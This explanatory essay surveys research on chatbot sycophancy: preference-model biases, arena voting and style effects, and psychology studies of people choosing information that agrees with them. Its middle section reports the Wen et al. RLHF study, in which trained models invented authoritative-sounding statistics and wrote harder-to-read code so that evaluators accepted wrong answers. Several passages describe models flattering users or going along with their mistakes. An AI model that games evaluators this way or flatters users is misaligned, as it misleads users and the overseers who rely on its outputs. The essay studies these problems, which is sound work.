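The preference model used to train Claude 2 favoured the sycophantic reply over the bare correction 95% of the time. That often-quoted figure compares a detailed, confident explanation with a one-line dismissal, so it may reflect a preference for detail as much as for agreement. The helpful correction is a fairer comparison, and the preference model usually chose it over the sycophantic reply. On the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions, though, the model still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

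People did somewhat better. Five crowd-workers judged each pair of sycophantic and helpful replies, and on the hardest misconceptions the average worker chose the sycophantic one in over 35% of cases. A majority vote among the five chose it less often. The workers had no internet access and were trying to tell which reply to someone else's mistaken belief was true. Their errors show how easily a good false argument fools people, but not how many would pick flattery about their own beliefs, which experiments with deliberately agreeable chatbots test more directly. Sharma and colleagues expected the workers to judge more reliably because they didn't hold the belief themselves. If so, users judging answers to their own questions might do worse, at least on subjects they can't check.

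When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation the preference model was scoring, it selected fewer sycophantic replies. This suggests that it could sometimes identify the truthful answer but scored it lower without the request. While Anthropic trained Claude 2 using this preference model, the chatbot became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but hardly more likely to change a factual answer to suit the user. In a separate test, the researchers used the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. This reduced both the repeated mistakes about poems and the changes to factual answers, though by less than when they added the request for truthful answers.

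### When the false answer is merely convincing

A model can also win approval for wrong answers without agreeing with anyone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve a coding problem, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

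For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, which makes it a direct test of training on picks. The other was trained on judgments from people who had evaluated arguments about such passages with no time limit. For the coding task, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, after noticing that their evaluators mostly relied on a couple of simple tests.

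| Source of the reward | Change in evaluators' approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes (reading) | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Untimed judgements (reading) | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two simple tests (coding) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After the model was trained on the untimed judgements, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They were making an effort, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's.

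The trained models had learned to argue better for wrong answers. They invented authoritative-sounding statistics, and they kept their arguments consistent, while the untrained model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Running code therefore helps users only when their tests catch the faults.

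As a check, the researchers also trained models on actual correctness. Those models did improve at the tasks and misled evaluators far less often, so the reward was at fault. The experiment couldn't test for sycophancy in the strict sense because no user had stated a belief, but it showed something close to it, a model getting better at seeming right to a hurried reader. Someone choosing between two ChatGPT answers in the middle of a task probably spends less than three minutes deciding.

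### The same words at a different speed

A pick can even depend on how the text reaches the screen. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied compar:IA, a voting site that the French government runs. From March 2026, when a visitor typed a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site chose at random between reusing the stored answer, which saved money, and generating a fresh one. Fresh answers streamed onto the screen as the model wrote them and took a median of 4.3 seconds, while stored answers took 0.3 seconds.

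Among answers to the same prompt, showing a stored answer, which appears faster, lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote (one that wasn't a tie) by 25.8 percentage points. The site's designers had expected speed to help, writing in *compar:IA* (2026) that faster responses "may be perceived as more fluent or reliable".

Chen and colleagues then looked at 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both formats, streamed and shown all at once, with identical wording. The texts won 57% of their decisive votes when streamed and 29% when shown all at once.

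Voters could also tick descriptions of the answers. When a text appeared at once, they were 23.2 points less likely to call it complete, 12.2 points more likely to call it superficial and 7.0 points more likely to call it incorrect. The words were the same, so the extra "incorrect" ratings can't have come from checking the facts. Developers who ask users to explain their picks, in order to separate accuracy from style, may get reasons that users made up to fit a choice they had already made.

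The study can't show why this happened. Text that appears gradually may look like it took more effort, or people may find it easier to follow. Slowness alone made little difference. Among streamed answers, doubling the wait raised the chance of winning by about 1.4 percentage points at most. Many of the repeated prompts were short, such as a request for the capital of France, and a single prompt accounted for 19% of the answers that could have come from storage. But trivial questions don't explain the penalty, because it was larger for long answers than for short ones.

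A taste for agreement can't explain the effect, since an identical text agrees with the user equally at either speed. The effect should be smaller when a chatbot streams both answers at the same speed. But it shows how much a pick can depend on something that isn't recorded in either the text or the label.

### Arena votes and their corrections

Arena operators have known for years that presentation wins votes, and they have tried to subtract it. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group then running Chatbot Arena added style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

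log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

Here γ measures how much a style feature helps an answer win, and the strengths are estimated after accounting for style. For length, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum, so 20 words against 40 counts as a big difference and 500 against 520 as almost none. Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold type. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell in the rankings and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

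Arena's *Sentiment Control* extended the method to emojis and tone, using a Gemini model to classify each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot for insults and enjoy getting them. A cheerful tone is much closer to sycophancy than bold type is, but a cheerful answer can still tell users they are wrong.

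The best-known case of a model built for such votes is the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in the arena in April 2025. It came second on the leaderboard, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users found that the released version lacked the "expressive, emoji-filled responses" of the one in the arena, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). When they switched on style control, the experimental version dropped from second to fifth, The Decoder reported. The released version ranked 32nd, according to a social-media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

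*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts. The arena version was wordier, more enthusiastic and more engaging in nearly every pair. The episode shows that a company can gain many leaderboard places by changing a model's manner, but it can't show what training on votes does by itself, because Meta has not published how it tuned the arena version.

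Companies can get a similar result by privately testing many versions and publishing only the best. Some companies did this on Chatbot Arena, according to research by Singh and colleagues cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

The corrections have their own weakness, because good answers may really be longer and better organised. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive French-language votes from compar:IA. After they controlled for length, vocabulary and other features, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, and one with a vocabulary one standard deviation more varied had nearly 17% higher odds. Those odds turn an even contest into roughly 53–47 and 54–46. The advantage of bold text fell from 15.8% in conversations with a single exchange to 3.1% in longer ones.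 Perhaps people pay less attention to formatting once they are absorbed in a subject, but users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

### How well picks track quality

Picks still carry some information about quality. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French voters' ranking of models with scores on tests that don't depend on anyone's taste. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders matched perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, across 38 models. With GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it was 0.75 across 32 models. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlations to 0.70 and 0.74, a change small enough to be chance. Correcting for length and language as well lowered them to 0.64 and 0.66, so the corrections may remove some real differences in quality.

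Single picks are noisier. In *Search Arena* (2025), three experts judged 100 pairs of answers from chatbots that search the web. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users' choices 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random voting. The paper treats a vote as a personal preference, not a verdict on correctness.

A ranking of models also doesn't show whether voters prefer wrong answers that flatter them. Voters can rank strong models above weak ones, because strong models are better at most things, and still pick the wrong answer whenever it flatters them. When a chatbot offers two answers from the same model, or from two close versions of it, the difference in ability is small, so tone or agreement with the user can influence the pick more.

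Findeis and colleagues come closest to testing this directly. They used a Gemini model to label 10,000 English-language arena conversations from summer 2024, marking which answer in each pair was more factually correct and which one agreed with the user even though the user was wrong. They did the same for MultiPref, in which recruited experts and non-experts compared answers, and for PRISM, a collection of conversations about controversial subjects. They then scored how closely people's choices followed each trait, with 0 meaning chance. The table converts those scores into percentages.

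| Votes | Pairs where one answer was more correct | Voters chose the more correct answer | Pairs where one answer agreed with a mistaken user more | Voters chose the agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 30% | about 68% | 5% | about 65% |
| MultiPref | 14% | about 76% | 2% | about 32% |
| PRISM | 26% | about 76% | 5% | about 46% |

When the Gemini model rated one answer more accurate than the other, people in all three collections mostly chose that answer. In the arena, though, they also mostly chose the answer that went along with a user's mistake. Both can be true because that second choice came up in only about one pair in twenty. But those are the pairs in which a pick would teach a chatbot to be sycophantic, and arena visitors, like ChatGPT users, write the prompts and judge the answers themselves.

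The 65% is tentative because it rests on roughly 500 pairs and on a Gemini model's labels for which users were mistaken. Arena voters also strongly disliked refusals and, in the few pairs where one answer was more offensive, chose the more offensive one about 87% of the time. Some of the users labeled mistaken may have been setting up a joke or a piece of fiction and wanted the chatbot to play along. The recruited MultiPref annotators, by contrast, rejected the agreeing answer about two times in three, so a developer who studied only hired annotators could conclude that picks discourage this kind of agreement while its own users' picks were encouraging it.

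## When people choose information that agrees with them

The arena voters who picked answers that went along with a user's mistake didn't explain why. Psychologists were studying this kind of choice decades before chatbots existed. They distinguish several processes, each of which can make a belief seem better supported than it is.

Someone with a cold believes that antibiotics cured their last one. A web search turns up two articles, "Antibiotics got me back to work in three days" and "Why antibiotics don't work on colds". Opening only the first is selective exposure, which means choosing information that fits one's views over information that challenges them. Reading both, but taking the first at face value and looking hard for flaws in the second, is biased evaluation, which *Understanding dynamics of polarization via multiagent social simulation* traces to work by Lord and colleagues.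 Either could come from motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion because one wants it to be true. For example, the person might badly want a cure to exist because they have a wedding on Saturday.

Without the wedding, the person has no stake in the answer and just wants to check the idea, so they ask some friends who took antibiotics for a cold whether they got better. They all did. Friends who took nothing also got better, because colds clear up by themselves, but nobody asked them. Psychologists use the term "positive test strategy" for checking the cases where one expects to find what one is looking for. This strategy can produce many confirmations even when the person has no wish to confirm the idea.

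The signals that chatbot companies log don't match these processes exactly. A user choosing between two answers side by side can read both first, so the pick mostly reflects evaluation. A regeneration is a little closer to selective exposure, since the user leaves one answer hoping for a different one, but the user has no headline showing what the next answer will say.

### Festinger's theory and an early test

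The psychologist Leon Festinger set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel when two things they know or believe don't fit together, such as having just finished a course of antibiotics and learning that it did nothing. Soley (1981), in *A Set Theory Investigation of the Selective Exposure Hypothesis*, lists the ways to reduce it under the theory. A person can see the matter differently, add information that supports the choice, or decide that the conflicting fact is irrelevant. The theory therefore predicts that someone who has made a decision will seek out support for it and avoid criticism of it. But oddly, it also predicts that people will seek out opposing information when dissonance reaches its maximum.

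An experiment by Adams in 1961 was one of the first tests of whether people choose information that agrees with them. Mothers said whether they thought heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then chose to hear a speech for one side or the other. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) reports that they overwhelmingly chose the speech that agreed with them. This preference was slightly stronger among mothers who had just heard a speech they agreed with than among those who had just heard one that contradicted them. If discomfort drove the choice, the mothers who had been contradicted should have had the stronger preference.

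### Agreeable information that nobody sought

By the mid-1960s, the evidence for the theory looked weak. Sears and Freedman reviewed fourteen published laboratory studies and judged that only three supported it. The other eleven showed no preference, gave unclear results or showed that people preferred information that disagreed with them.

Studies outside the laboratory found that audiences mostly agreed with what they read and heard. Sears and Freedman (1967), in *Selective Exposure to Information*, distinguished this match from a preference for supportive information. A farmer who takes a farming paper for the crop prices also gets its editorials, which probably match farmers' views. Education, race and religion could similarly explain much of the match, which Sears and Freedman called "de facto selectivity".

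The objection also applies to chatbot logs. If a chatbot already tends to agree with people, its users will keep many agreeable answers, and a count of kept answers would suggest that they prefer agreement even if they don't. To tell whether they do, a developer has to know what other answers they were offered.

Soley thought the two reviewers had overreached, because some of the studies they counted against the theory may have tested something else, and they had missed several that were available at the time. Soley also objected that researchers used the same name for choosing information that fits a long-held attitude and choosing information that fits a decision just made in a laboratory. Soley thought there was decent evidence for the first and almost none for the second. Brijball's *Post-purchase advertisement readership behaviour and repeat purchase intentions of motor vehicle consumers*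 surveyed 200 new-car buyers, who had just made a big decision, and found that most did not read car advertisements selectively after the purchase.

Soley also ran an experiment that suggests a different motive. Two weeks after measuring people's views of various political figures, Soley left each person in an otherwise empty room with books attributed to those figures. Familiarity with the figures and their importance to the person together explained which book people picked up much better than agreement did. People may sometimes choose what they recognise, and most of us recognise our own side's arguments more easily.

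More recent work tends to treat chance and choice as working together. Repetto (2023), in *Attitudes in a Polarized World*, describes people keeping their views consistent through both segregated surroundings and their own selections. Some selectivity is hard to attribute to surroundings, however. In a German study of the refugee debate, *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs*, political ideology predicted selective exposure although none of the media examined offered a one-sided environment. The researchers suspect that a sense of threat drove people's choices.

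### Pooling the experiments

Hart and colleagues pooled 91 studies, with 300 separate groups and just under 8,000 participants, and settled much of the argument about whether people prefer agreeable information on average. In a typical study, people reported an attitude or made a decision, then chose what to read from a list of titles or summaries, half of which supported their attitude or decision. The pooled preference for agreeable information was d = 0.36, where d measures a difference relative to the spread between individuals and 0 means no preference.

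That number, 0.36, is easier to understand as a choice between two articles. Where studies recorded choices, Hart and colleagues calculated the effect by taking the natural logarithm of the odds and dividing by 1.81. Reversing that calculation gives odds of e^(0.36 × 1.81), or about 1.92 to 1. So if people had time to read only one article, about 66% would choose one that agreed with them over one that challenged them. Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau that it was "good news" that people look at the other side about one time in three.

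Results vary a lot around the average. The last column below applies the same conversion to some of the conditions Hart and colleagues compared, so it is a rough guide for studies that used ratings instead of choices.

| Condition | Groups | d | Would choose the agreeable item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 300 | 0.36 | 66% |
| Topic tied to lasting values | 120 | 0.51 | 72% |
| Topic not tied to values | 180 | 0.24 | 61% |
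| Politics | 72 | 0.46 | 70% |
| Health and personal development | 69 | 0.36 | 66% |
| Business and organisational decisions | 70 | 0.20 | 59% |
| People unsure of their view | 40 | 0.45 | 69% |
| People confident of their view | 36 | 0.23 | 60% |
| Agreeable information from poor sources | 23 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Agreeable information more useful for a task | 17 | 0.54 | 73% |
| Challenging information more useful for a task | 11 | −0.39 | 33% |

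Unsure people lean further towards information that agrees with them. Hart and colleagues' explanation is that people who expect to be able to answer a challenge have less reason to avoid it. The quality of the arguments has a similar effect. In a 1969 experiment by Lowin, people offered arguments from experts preferred the ones on their own side, while people offered arguments from novices preferred the opposing ones, perhaps because they enjoy refuting a novice's case against them. A chatbot writes fluently on both sides of most questions, which resembles the expert condition more than the novice one.

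Commitment to a view also strengthened the preference for information that agrees with it. In studies that varied commitment, d was 0.15 among people with little and 0.43 among people with a lot. Closed-mindedness strengthened the preference as well, though that comparison had only six groups at each end.

For regenerations, the most relevant comparison is between people whose views had just been challenged and people whose views hadn't. Frey asked participants to decide whether to extend a store manager's contract. Those who then read criticism of their decision had a stronger preference for supportive reading than those who read praise. Across all the studies, though, people who had been challenged did not prefer supportive information more than people who had read nothing beforehand. People who had first received support showed a weaker preference, but not in the smaller set of studies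 that deliberately varied whether people met support or a challenge first. This evidence gives little reason to expect that users contradicted by a first answer will especially want agreement in the second.

Time pressure might matter, and many people use chatbots in a hurry. Smith and colleagues found that people preparing to express their opinion preferred agreeable information more strongly under time pressure (d = 0.99) than when they had plenty of time (d = 0.26). But Fischer and colleagues found that distracting people with a second task removed the preference, which suggests that picking out agreeable information takes some thought. I don't know how to combine these results to predict what someone both hurried and distracted would do, and the wider literature hasn't settled it either.

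### Wanting to be right, or wanting to win

People preferred challenging information in only one condition, when it was more useful for an upcoming task. Hart and colleagues count this as evidence that a wish for accuracy can override a wish for comfort. But the typical task was preparing for a debate or writing an essay for the other side, and people preparing for a debate read opposing arguments to rebut them.

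Personal stakes are a purer test of wanting to be right, and they did not reduce the preference for agreeing information. When the topic could affect people's own lives, d was 0.39, against 0.35 when it couldn't. Albarracín gives the examples of having a house inspected before buying it, however much one likes it, and getting a second opinion before surgery. These fit the finding about usefulness better than the one about stakes, because a buyer can act on an inspection report.

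*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* also has limits as a guide to chatbot feedback. University students made up 84% of the groups, and the 13 groups drawn from other or mixed populations showed a stronger preference, at 0.66. Hart and colleagues left out studies of how much people liked material they had already read, but a side-by-side pick largely records that kind of liking. The experiments mostly asked which side people chose to hear about, on questions such as abortion or a manager's contract, and choosing to read one's own side doesn't show a preference for false statements over true ones.

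Biased evaluation might make up some of the difference, but Hart and colleagues knew of no pooled estimate of it in 2009. For memory, an earlier meta-analysis had put the preference for agreeable information at 0.23, but flaws in the older studies had inflated that figure. Frimer (2017) lists memory as another route to confirmation.

### When looking for confirmation is a good test

Hart and colleagues also excluded studies of positive testing, because people who ask a question expecting a "yes" can still get a "no". The classic example is Wason's number game from 1960, in which players are told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule and propose other sets of three to work out the rule. Many guess "numbers going up by two", try 6, 8, 10 and a few similar sets, which all fit, and then announce the wrong answer with some confidence. The rule is "increasing numbers", and they would have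 had to try a set like 2, 4, 7 to discover their mistake.

Psychologists often called this confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that it was usually a sensible habit and that Wason's game was designed to make it fail. They distinguished testing a case you expect to fit from avoiding evidence against your guess. If the secret rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a player who tried 1, 3, 5 hoping for a "yes" would have got a "no" and learned that their guess was wrong.

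The better kind of test depends on how common the thing is. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have a certain illness, and a doctor has a theory that picks out 100 people, 60 of them correctly. Checking someone the theory picks out exposes an error 40 times in 100. Checking someone it doesn't pick out exposes an error only when the doctor happens on one of the 40 missed patients among 9,900 people, or about 0.4% of the time. In general, if the theory picks out about as many cases as really exist, and both make up a share p of the population, then

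chance that a positive test exposes an error / chance that a negative test does = (1 − p) / p

When p is 1%, positive tests are 99 times as likely as negative tests to reveal a mistake. The two are equally likely to do so when p is 50%, and negative tests do better above that.

Nearly everyone recovers from a cold, so if you ask people who took antibiotics whether they got better, nearly all will say yes. The revealing cases are the people who took nothing. Klayman and Ha describe a similar problem when only one kind of test is practical. For example, a university can see how the applicants it admitted turned out, but it learns almost nothing about those it rejected.

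People can also ask a question so leading that they learn nothing from the answer. In experiments by Snyder and Swann, people asked to find out whether someone was an extrovert often chose the question, "What would you do if you wanted to liven things ..." Introverts can answer that as well as extroverts can. In later studies, people chose more informative questions when they had the option, though they still liked questions where a "yes" would confirm the idea they were testing.

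Asking a chatbot which antibiotic clears up a cold fastest presupposes that antibiotics work on colds. A user might pick an answer that names a drug because it fits the question, without particularly wanting to hear that antibiotics work.

A fairly simple change to how the question is asked may help. Tweney and colleagues reran Wason's game with two invented labels, DAX for sets that fitted the rule and MED for all the others. Players made even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they solved the puzzle far more often, because they now had two ideas and looked for examples of each.

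### What people are shown and what they click

People's choices are harder to study on the web than with laboratory lists, because a search engine or social network has already selected what they see. To address Sears and Freedman's objection there, researchers have to record both what appeared on the screen and what people did next.

A study of Google Search during the 2018 and 2020 US elections compared the results Google showed people with the ones they followed. According to Northeastern University, the researchers analysed 102,114 search results for 275 participants in 2018 and 226,035 for 418 participants in 2020, and used surveys to establish participants' politics. Political leaning had a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how much partisan and unreliable news Google showed people, but a more consistent relationship with the results they followed.

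An early version of the study, which Tech Policy Press covered in *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude*, found that strong partisans on both sides visited substantially more partisan and unreliable news than their search results contained. They probably reached much of it without searching, since people can go straight to a site they like.

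Quartz reports that Google did show some participants in the study highly partisan and unreliable news. It also mentions a 2015 study by Facebook employees that found users' choices mattered more than the algorithm on Facebook. Still, the Google result is some of the better evidence that people add their own bias to what a system offers them.

Despite this tilt, many people also use news sources favoured by the other side. Hart and colleagues cite a 2004 Pew survey in which 34% of Republicans regularly watched Fox News, as did 20% of Democrats. For CNN, the figures were 28% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans. The split was much wider for programmes built around a host's opinions, with Republicans about five times as likely as Democrats to watch *The O'Reilly Factor* regularly and seven times as likely to listen to Rush Limbaugh. News channels also offer weather, sport and election results,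 which interest people of either party, whereas people who tuned in to Limbaugh knew which views they would hear.

### Where to expect a tilt

If chatbot users behave like the people in these studies, their preference for agreement should be strongest on topics tied to their values, such as politics, religion and how to bring up children. It should also appear when they are privately unsure, or when they have already committed themselves, for instance by sending an angry message and then asking whether it was fair. On the average topic, a reasonable starting guess is that people choose to hear from the side they agree with about twice as often as the other side. The ratio could be much lower when the choice is between an agreeable falsehood and a truth, since many people would drop the false answer once they recognised it as false.

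Users should care more about accuracy than agreement when they are about to use the answer and will find out if it is wrong. Someone whose program has to run this afternoon gains nothing from being falsely told that it works. The same goes for a student preparing for a hostile viva or a tenant checking a lease before signing it. The topic alone doesn't determine what a user wants. Someone who asks "Is my business plan any good?" the week before a meeting with the bank wants criticism, but may want praise if they ask the week after.

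Health questions have high stakes, and people asking them often want comfort. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* reports an experiment in which people who had been given reason to worry about their health preferred reassuring information, possibly even when it conflicted with their own opinion. The researchers call their conclusions tentative. If they are right, a frightened user might choose a reassuring answer over one that matches their opinion, and a chatbot trained on that choice would learn to reassure users.

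The user with the cold had practical reasons to want the truth, since a useless course of antibiotics costs money and can upset the stomach. But people can only judge usefulness by what they already believe. To someone who thinks antibiotics cure colds, an answer that helps them choose one seems more useful than a correction, which seems to miss the point.

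## Whether people prefer chatbots that agree with them

A leading question, such as which antibiotic clears up a cold fastest, can bias a chatbot's answer before anyone has regenerated or picked an answer. Whether people like the agreeable answers they get is a separate question.

### Questions that lean one way

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants on how people search for information. In the first, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine or future gas prices and wrote a search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis judged which way each term leaned. Most terms were neutral, but 9% to 34% leaned one way, depending on the topic, and the lean tended to match what the person already believed. The correlations between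 belief and lean were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24, but reached 0.34 when people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

Only 8% of the food-and-drink group said they had worded their search to confirm a belief, and excluding that 8% barely changed the result. This is consistent with Klayman and Ha's account of people who test an idea by looking for cases that fit it.

To test how the wording of a search affects beliefs, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people search terms such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". After people searched Google, their beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned term on all six topics, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. They then showed 774 people ChatGPT's (GPT-3.5) reply to one of two opposite queries. Beliefs again differed in the direction of the query, by about half a standard deviation for gas prices,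 crime and nuclear energy, even though the replies acknowledged the other side.

Searching a second time didn't weaken the link between people's initial and final beliefs, although the study had only 130 participants. A retry based on the same assumption may well return similar answers.

Sharma, Liao and Xiao reported a related problem in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024). In their experiments, people asked more one-sided questions when using a search tool built on a language model than when using a conventional search engine. The bias was stronger when the tool's answers favored their opinion.

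Models newer than GPT-3.5 also follow the user's lead. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) wrote two opening messages with opposite leanings for each of 30 decisions. When the decision was how much of $3 to send to a stranger, for example, one message leaned towards sending a substantial amount and the other towards sending little or nothing. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o mostly gave more arguments for the side the user leaned towards. Conlon and Schwardmann estimate from a regression that the first replies raised about 31% of the possible considerations on the user's side and about 20% of those on the other. They sent the same messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found a similar average, with no clear trend over time.

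*Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (Du, 2025) suggests, without data, that chatbots agree with users because language models produce text that fits what came before. A question like "Why is the theory X definitely true?" therefore tends to get a reply that assumes X is true, and later replies have to fit that one too. Users may not need to state a view, since Penn State reports that models mirrored users' political views more when they could infer those views from the conversation. A user with no firm view can get agreement either way. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), "Are movies getting longer, or is it just me?" tends to get an affirming reply, and so does the same question with "shorter".

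Leading questions therefore add to the agreeable answers that users keep without ever having turned down a more accurate one.

Leung and Urminsky also tested a chatbot that followed the user's lead less closely. They asked 793 people to write a question about how age affects mental abilities. One version of the chatbot gave the most relevant answer, while another gave an equally long answer with pros, cons and several perspectives. People who got the broader answer then had a more positive view of ageing minds, averaging 3.98 against 3.40 for the other group. The two groups rated their answers about equally useful and relevant.

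That result is promising for accuracy, but the study didn't score anyone's beliefs as right or wrong, so a changed belief isn't necessarily a better one. A balanced answer about ageing is also much easier to accept than being told that you behaved badly.

### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum's readers. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it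 for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

The table gives the difference that agreement made, in points on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, claimed source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
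| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeing ones.

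The effects on liking are consistent but not large. In the live chats, the difference in quality ratings was roughly 0.33 standard deviations, estimated from the confidence interval. This is close to the 0.36 that Hart and colleagues found for people's choices of what to read. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person whose chatbot had agreed would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time.

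Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral chatbot, because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. So the experiments show that people prefer endorsement to disapproval, but not how they would rate an answer that sided with them on one point and with the other person on another.

A friendlier tone did little for the disapproving replies. In the first experiment, the researchers wrote each reply in both a warm, human-like style and a flat, machine-like one, and the style had no measurable effect on how people rated the reply's quality or whether they wanted to return. People may therefore still prefer an endorsement to a kindly worded correction, at least when the subject is their own conduct. In the second experiment, people who believed a human had written the reply rated it more highly than those who didn't, but agreement influenced both groups to a similar degree.

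Nor did people think of themselves as choosing flattery. Participants often described the agreeing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

### Political views and love lives

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar result on politics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the three experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One group used the default model, another used a version instructed to validate their views, and a third used a version instructed to question them. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, using GPT-5 and 1,019 participants. The third had 1,183 participants and added Claude and Gemini.

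People consistently preferred validating chatbots to disagreeable ones, and validating chatbots were the ones they chose to interact with. Talking to a validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People also judged the disagreeable chatbots highly biased and the validating ones unbiased.

In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave one-sided facts, while others validated or disagreed with users without giving any facts. The one-sided facts did most to make attitudes extreme, and the validation did most to make the conversation enjoyable. This suggests that people might enjoy a chatbot that acknowledges why they hold a view and then gives them evidence from both sides nearly as much as one that only agrees. Cheng and colleagues'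 result on tone suggests that the acknowledgement would need to be more than a warm manner.

The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment by Hall and Hart. Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. Those who got a validating chatbot found it more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again, but those who got a challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The third, a popular chatbot with no special instructions, had much the same effect as the validating one on appeal, enjoyment and how much thought people put in.

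Both groups could be reporting accurately. A user might well find the chatbot that challenged them more instructive and still not want to talk to it again. So what developers learn depends on what they ask. ChatGPT has shown the question "Which response do you prefer?" beside paired answers. That wording probably measures enjoyment more than "Which response taught you something?" would.

### When more agreement is worse

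The main contrary evidence comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, whose participants liked a more agreeable chatbot less. They recruited 1,510 US adults in March 2026 and gave each ten of the 30 decisions, most with real money attached. Participants estimated a tax bill, divided savings between now and next week, or set a price for a lottery ticket. They said which way they were leaning, then were randomly assigned either to decide straight away or to talk to one of two chatbots first. One chatbot had instructions meant to imitate an ordinary consumer product, and the other had extra instructions to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

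The ordinary chatbot was already agreeable, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. The researchers acted on one of those choices for a random 1% of participants, which gave participants a small reason to answer truthfully. Participants rated conversations with the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. They were probably also less likely to choose it again, though the evidence for this was weaker (p < 0.10).

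One possible reason is that the more sycophantic chatbot was less helpful. On questions with a right answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic one reduced them by less, although that difference wasn't always statistically significant. It also left people more certain of their answers, and that they still didn't prefer it suggests they want more than certainty from a chatbot.

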